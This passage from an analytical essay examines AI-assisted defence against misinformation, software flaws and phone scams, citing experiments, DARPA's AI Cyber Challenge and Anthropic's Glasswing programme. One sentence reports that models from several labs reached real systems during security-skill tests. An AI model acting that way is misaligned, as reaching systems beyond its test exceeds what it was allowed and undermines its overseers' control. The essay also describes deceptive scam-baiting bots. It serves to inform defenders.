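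Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this side effect in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. They showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong social media posts containing fact-checks, tips for judging news or news coverage of misinformation. Participants then rated true and false statements on a four-point scale. In the United States and Poland, most of these posts made people more sceptical of true statements, and many also reduced belief in false ones. The posts had no significant effects in Hong Kong.

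Belief in true statements usually fell less than belief in false ones, but people see far more true news than false news. In the United States, fact-checks that focused on who had made a false claim lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.11. Suppose 95 of the next 100 news items a person sees are true. If both effects carried over to every item, the person's total belief would fall by about 1.8 points for the false items and about 10 for the true ones. For the fact-check to do more good than harm, almost a quarter of the items would have to be false.

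This calculation gives a point of belief the same weight in every case, although wrongly believing that a vaccine is dangerous may do more damage than doubting several accurate stories about politics. Both the benefit and the harm had also disappeared when Hoes and colleagues surveyed the American participants again a week later.

The experiment didn't test inoculation. The closest intervention it tested was a set of standard tips for spotting fake news, which did not significantly increase scepticism in any of the countries. The researchers had written alternative tips about recognising bias in the hope of avoiding that side effect, but these increased scepticism in the United States and Poland. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News* found a similar problem with tips about health information.

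Researchers disagree about whether inoculation has this side effect. Much of the dispute concerns Bad News, a game in which players learn manipulation techniques by pretending to spread fake news. *Re-examining the bad news game* re-analyzes earlier experiments and reports that, with two exceptions, the game made people more likely to call news false without making them better at telling true news from false.

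In reply, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They found that games and videos helped people tell reliable from unreliable information without making them more suspicious in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the first re-analysis, which covered only eight studies. But Simchon's co-authors included Sander van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky, who had helped to develop the videos.

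*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* reached the opposite conclusion, based on 30 experiments with 30,530 people. In that analysis, inoculation did not make people better at telling true information from false, and it made them more inclined to judge information false. The two analyses used different statistical methods and different sets of experiments, so neither clearly refutes the other.

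Some warnings seem to avoid the problem. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, people's average belief in true claims was almost identical with and without the briefing. The briefing included a reminder that an attempt to persuade doesn't prove a claim false, which may have helped. When the researchers left the reminder out of the briefing for another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model's belief in true claims fell but its belief in false ones didn't. With the reminder, the model became much better at telling true claims from false ones. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues found that inoculation games also worked better when players practised and learned whether their answers were right (*Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*).

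Defenders can check for the side effect by testing each warning on true headlines as well as false ones before they pay to show it to millions of people.

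## Agents that patch software and waste scammers' time

Warnings, corrections and replies work only if people pay attention and change their minds. Some benevolent agents work without anyone's attention or agreement because they remove something the attacker depends on. For example, an AI system can find a flaw in a program and repair it. Computer security is therefore a fairer test of the claim that well-resourced defenders will keep smaller attackers in check.

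### When both sides put in more effort

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argued that the amount of attack spending needed to overcome each dollar of defence can change as both sides spend more, even if they increase their spending at the same rate. People often describe this offence-defence balance as a fixed ratio, such as three dollars to one. The paper compares defence to building a wall along a border. Half a wall is of little use because attackers can go round it, so a complete wall is worth much more than twice as much.

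Their model of software works in a similar way. A program has a fixed number of flaws, N. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D, and a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. On average:

**flaws that only the attacker knows = A × (N − D) ÷ N**

Suppose the program has ten flaws. If each side finds one, there is a 90% chance that they find different ones, so the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. The table's middle column shows the results as both sides find more. The last column assumes that the defender can repair only two flaws in time, however many it finds.

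| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender repairs all it finds | Usable flaws if the defender can repair only two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 8.0 |

In the original model, better tools help the attacker until each side can find half the flaws. After that, they help the defender, who eventually leaves the attacker no flaws to exploit. But if repairs don't keep up with discoveries, better tools never start helping the defender.

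The model also assumes that the two sides search independently, but if they use similar AI tools they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender. Another assumption is that nobody adds new flaws, although programmers do so all the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-term effect of automated searching was unclear, but they expected it to favour defence in the long run if defenders could find most flaws faster than new ones appeared.

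That depends on defenders making the effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that an attacker who invests something will beat a defender who invests nothing, whatever the balance would be at equal spending. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn doubts that a single measure of the balance is possible, because "balance" can refer to how easy attacks are, how much damage they do or how tempting they are. If there were many more attacks, defenders could stop a larger share of them and still suffer more damage.

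### What each side finds easier

An attacker needs only one way into a system, while the defender has to close them all. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says attackers can also use AI more freely, for two reasons (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). An attacking system gets a clear signal when it succeeds, which automated tools need, but it is often unclear whether a defending system has made anything safer. And a failed attack does the attacker little harm, whereas a bad repair to a working system can shut down the business it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

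Defenders have advantages too. Developers can search their own code for flaws before they release it, when there is nothing yet to attack. A single patch also fixes a flaw for every user who installs it, whereas a debunking chatbot needs a separate conversation with each person.

### A contest in automatic repair

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested how well AI could find and repair software flaws in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that worked without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source software, and the systems analysed 54 million lines of code.

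The seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The average patch took 45 minutes. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 patches for them. Because these totals combine all seven systems, they overstate what a defender could expect from one.

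DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, but a task could mean proving that a flaw existed or assessing a report of one, as well as writing a patch, according to *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, slides published by Trail of Bits, the security company that came second. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 patches, 43 for planted flaws and 11 for real ones. A defender who ran one system might pay much less per patch, because seven teams were searching the same code. The slides also show that all 11 patches for real flaws were for Java programs, and that the systems produced none for the six real flaws in C programs.

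After the contest, DARPA paid the finalists to look for flaws in important software and work with its maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they had found 83 flaws by March 2026. The finalists' systems can evidently find flaws outside a contest, although newer models have since found many more.

### Early access for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so they could find and fix software flaws before attackers had anything as good. Within about a month, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated as high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In June,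 Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations would join (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Repairs have gone much more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of such projects, who had patched 75 of them (14%). Most of the maintainers had had only a few weeks to respond. But a dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November listed 5,087 reported flaws of all severities, of which 629 (12%) had a known patch. Many of those reports were also recent. The true share is probably higher, because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it.

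Anthropic's critics use a lower figure. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public list of individual flaws, out of 37,966 total findings. VulnCheck had already noticed in September that the list and the dashboard disagreed. Dividing 217 by 37,966 makes the programme look worse than it is, because most findings had not reached a maintainer who could fix them. But even by the dashboard's figure, about seven in eight reported flaws have no known fix.

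Most of the delay comes from people having to check the AI's work. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, as Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It then launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves, which moves the work to volunteers who are already short of time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, went through 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no security flaw and six described minor ones. He had nine still to assess. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Community Notes has a similar problem, since AI can write far more notes than volunteers can rate.

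Organisations that repair their own code are much faster. Business customers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after the company released a security tool for them. According to the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand flaws in October (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). So the last column of the table, in which repairs stop at two, is too pessimistic for well-staffed projects but realistic for some small ones.

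VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic. It takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but successful defence could also explain the result, because attackers can't use a flaw that users have already patched.

Anthropic's list marks about 1,650 findings as duplicates, which VulnCheck counts against the programme. The duplicates also suggest that different searchers tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of the offence-defence balance. However, this overlap also means that an attacker with a similar tool may soon find a flaw that is still waiting for repair.

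### From a patch to a protected computer

Finding a flaw protects nobody until several other things have happened:

1. Someone confirms that the flaw is real and reports it privately to the maintainers.
2. The maintainers write and test a patch. For the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found, this took two weeks on average.
3. The maintainers release the patch as an update.
4. Each user or organisation installs the update, often after checking that it won't break anything else.

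Researchers usually keep a flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears, to give users time to update. Once the details are public, anyone who hasn't installed the patch is in more danger. Installing patches for flaws that attackers are already using typically takes three months, according to the ratings company Moody's, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine in October 2026.

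Suppose 1,000 computers run a program with a serious flaw, and attackers begin to exploit the flaw 30 days after the patch comes out. If 600 of the computers have the patch by then, it prevents 60% of the harm the flaw could have done. The patch is fully effective on every computer it reaches, and its effect doesn't fade, so the share of harm offset in the formula depends almost entirely on reach.

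AI speeds up finding flaws and writing patches more easily than it speeds up installation, which millions of separate organisations have to do. The NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly increase the number of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. In 2026 its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws in quick succession (The Record). On 1 December, after two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, the NCSC advised organisations to patch within hours and connect fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

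An organisation that patches within hours has little time to test the update. As Chismon warned, a patch that cuts off a company's remote access causes the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent. AI could help test updates faster, but he thought making automated defence safe enough to rely on was still an unsolved problem.

### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

If defending agents were winning, successful attacks should eventually become rarer. In late September, software makers were releasing patches at record rates and no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. But on 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, though it did not publish a count. The agency said attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*,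 2026). The attackers were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new. Good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

This is partly encouraging, because it means ordinary defences still work against attackers who use AI. The attacks were also easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier. But the victims hadn't taken precautions that security experts have recommended for years, and which would have protected them without a better AI than the attacker's. Giving the best models to 200 well-run organisations does little for the many others that neglect these precautions.

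Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data to a government commission, which received 303 reports of unauthorised access in September 2026 and 830 in the first 16 days of October (Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026)). That is a rise from about 10 a day to about 52. The commission had received fewer than 200 a month from April to June, and 1,256 in the whole of the previous financial year.

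The figures are preliminary and don't show how many of the attackers used AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says only that AI is thought to have helped in many cases. It also notes that one attack on a cloud provider can affect several of its customers, so the 830 reports may represent far fewer attacks. But the count leaves out financial and telecoms firms. Changes in reporting alone can't easily explain a fivefold rise in the daily rate, though one or two large attacks on shared providers could account for part of it.

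In both countries, attacks rose sharply even though defenders had early access. This does not show that defending agents failed, because there might have been many more successful attacks without them. Nobody has measured how many more.

### Repaired software and corrected people

A repaired software flaw stays fixed unless a later change brings it back, but a person who has given up one false belief can still pick up another. In the experiment after Charlie Kirk's death, talking to a debunking AI had no detectable effect on what people believed about a different attack a month later.

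Defenders could also eventually finish repairing a given version of a program, because it contains a limited number of flaws and each repair leaves attackers fewer to find. Propagandists can invent false stories without limit, so answering one doesn't reduce the number they can still tell. Garfinkel and Dafoe's hopeful long-run result is therefore unlikely to apply to propaganda, however much effort defenders put in.

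Defenders who repair software don't lose influence by being honest about who they are. A patch works equally well even if the user knows an AI wrote it, though the user has to trust the supplier enough to install it.

But a patch can't undo an attack that has already happened. The leaks reported in Japan between April and mid-October covered about 260 million personal records, with many people counted more than once, and no repair will make that information private again. Defending agents can also cause damage. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during tests of their security skills, which are largely the same skills that defenders want.

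### Bots that talk to telephone scammers

Many frauds depend on deceiving a person, so patching software won't stop them. AI can sometimes help catch these frauds when money is being transferred. At one bank with early access to Mythos Preview, the model helped staff detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Other defenders try to waste scammers' time.

In November 2024, the British phone company O2 introduced Daisy, a chatbot that answers calls from scammers in the voice of an elderly woman and talks about knitting and family for as long as they will listen. O2 said Daisy had kept many of them on the line for up to 40 minutes. Apate, an Australian company that grew out of Macquarie University, runs large numbers of bots with different voices and personalities. In 2023 its founder, Dali Kaafar, said early versions kept scammers talking for an average of about five minutes, and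 the goal was 40.

Bots that waste scammers' time deceive the people they talk to. Zurich researchers seriously damaged trust when they did this on r/changemyview. Few people would object to deceiving scammers, though, because scammers are trying to rob someone. RAND judged a similar idea unpromising for terrorist recruiters, but scammers are probably easier to fool because they call thousands of strangers and can't vet each one.

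The companies have measured how many minutes of scammers' time their bots waste, but not whether fewer people lose money, and the effect on losses may be much smaller. Suppose a scam call centre has 100 staff who each spend eight hours a day on the phone, or 48,000 minutes. A single 40-minute call with Daisy uses up less than 0.1% of that. To take up a tenth of the staff's time, the bots would need 120 calls of that length every day, or 960 calls at Apate's early average of five minutes. Even then, the number of victims would fall by a tenth only if time was what limited the scammers. If they were limited by a shortage of phone numbers or ways to move the money, the number might hardly fall.

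O2's and Apate's approach also works only while the scammers are human. A scammer who uses AI to make calls can run a thousand other conversations at the same time, so they lose almost nothing when one is with a bot.

The information the bots gather during calls may be more useful than the time they waste. A scammer who thinks a victim is about to pay may reveal which bank account the money should go to. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia began working with Apate to use such information. A bank that blocks the account protects all its customers, as a patch protects all the users of a program, but only until the scammer opens another account.
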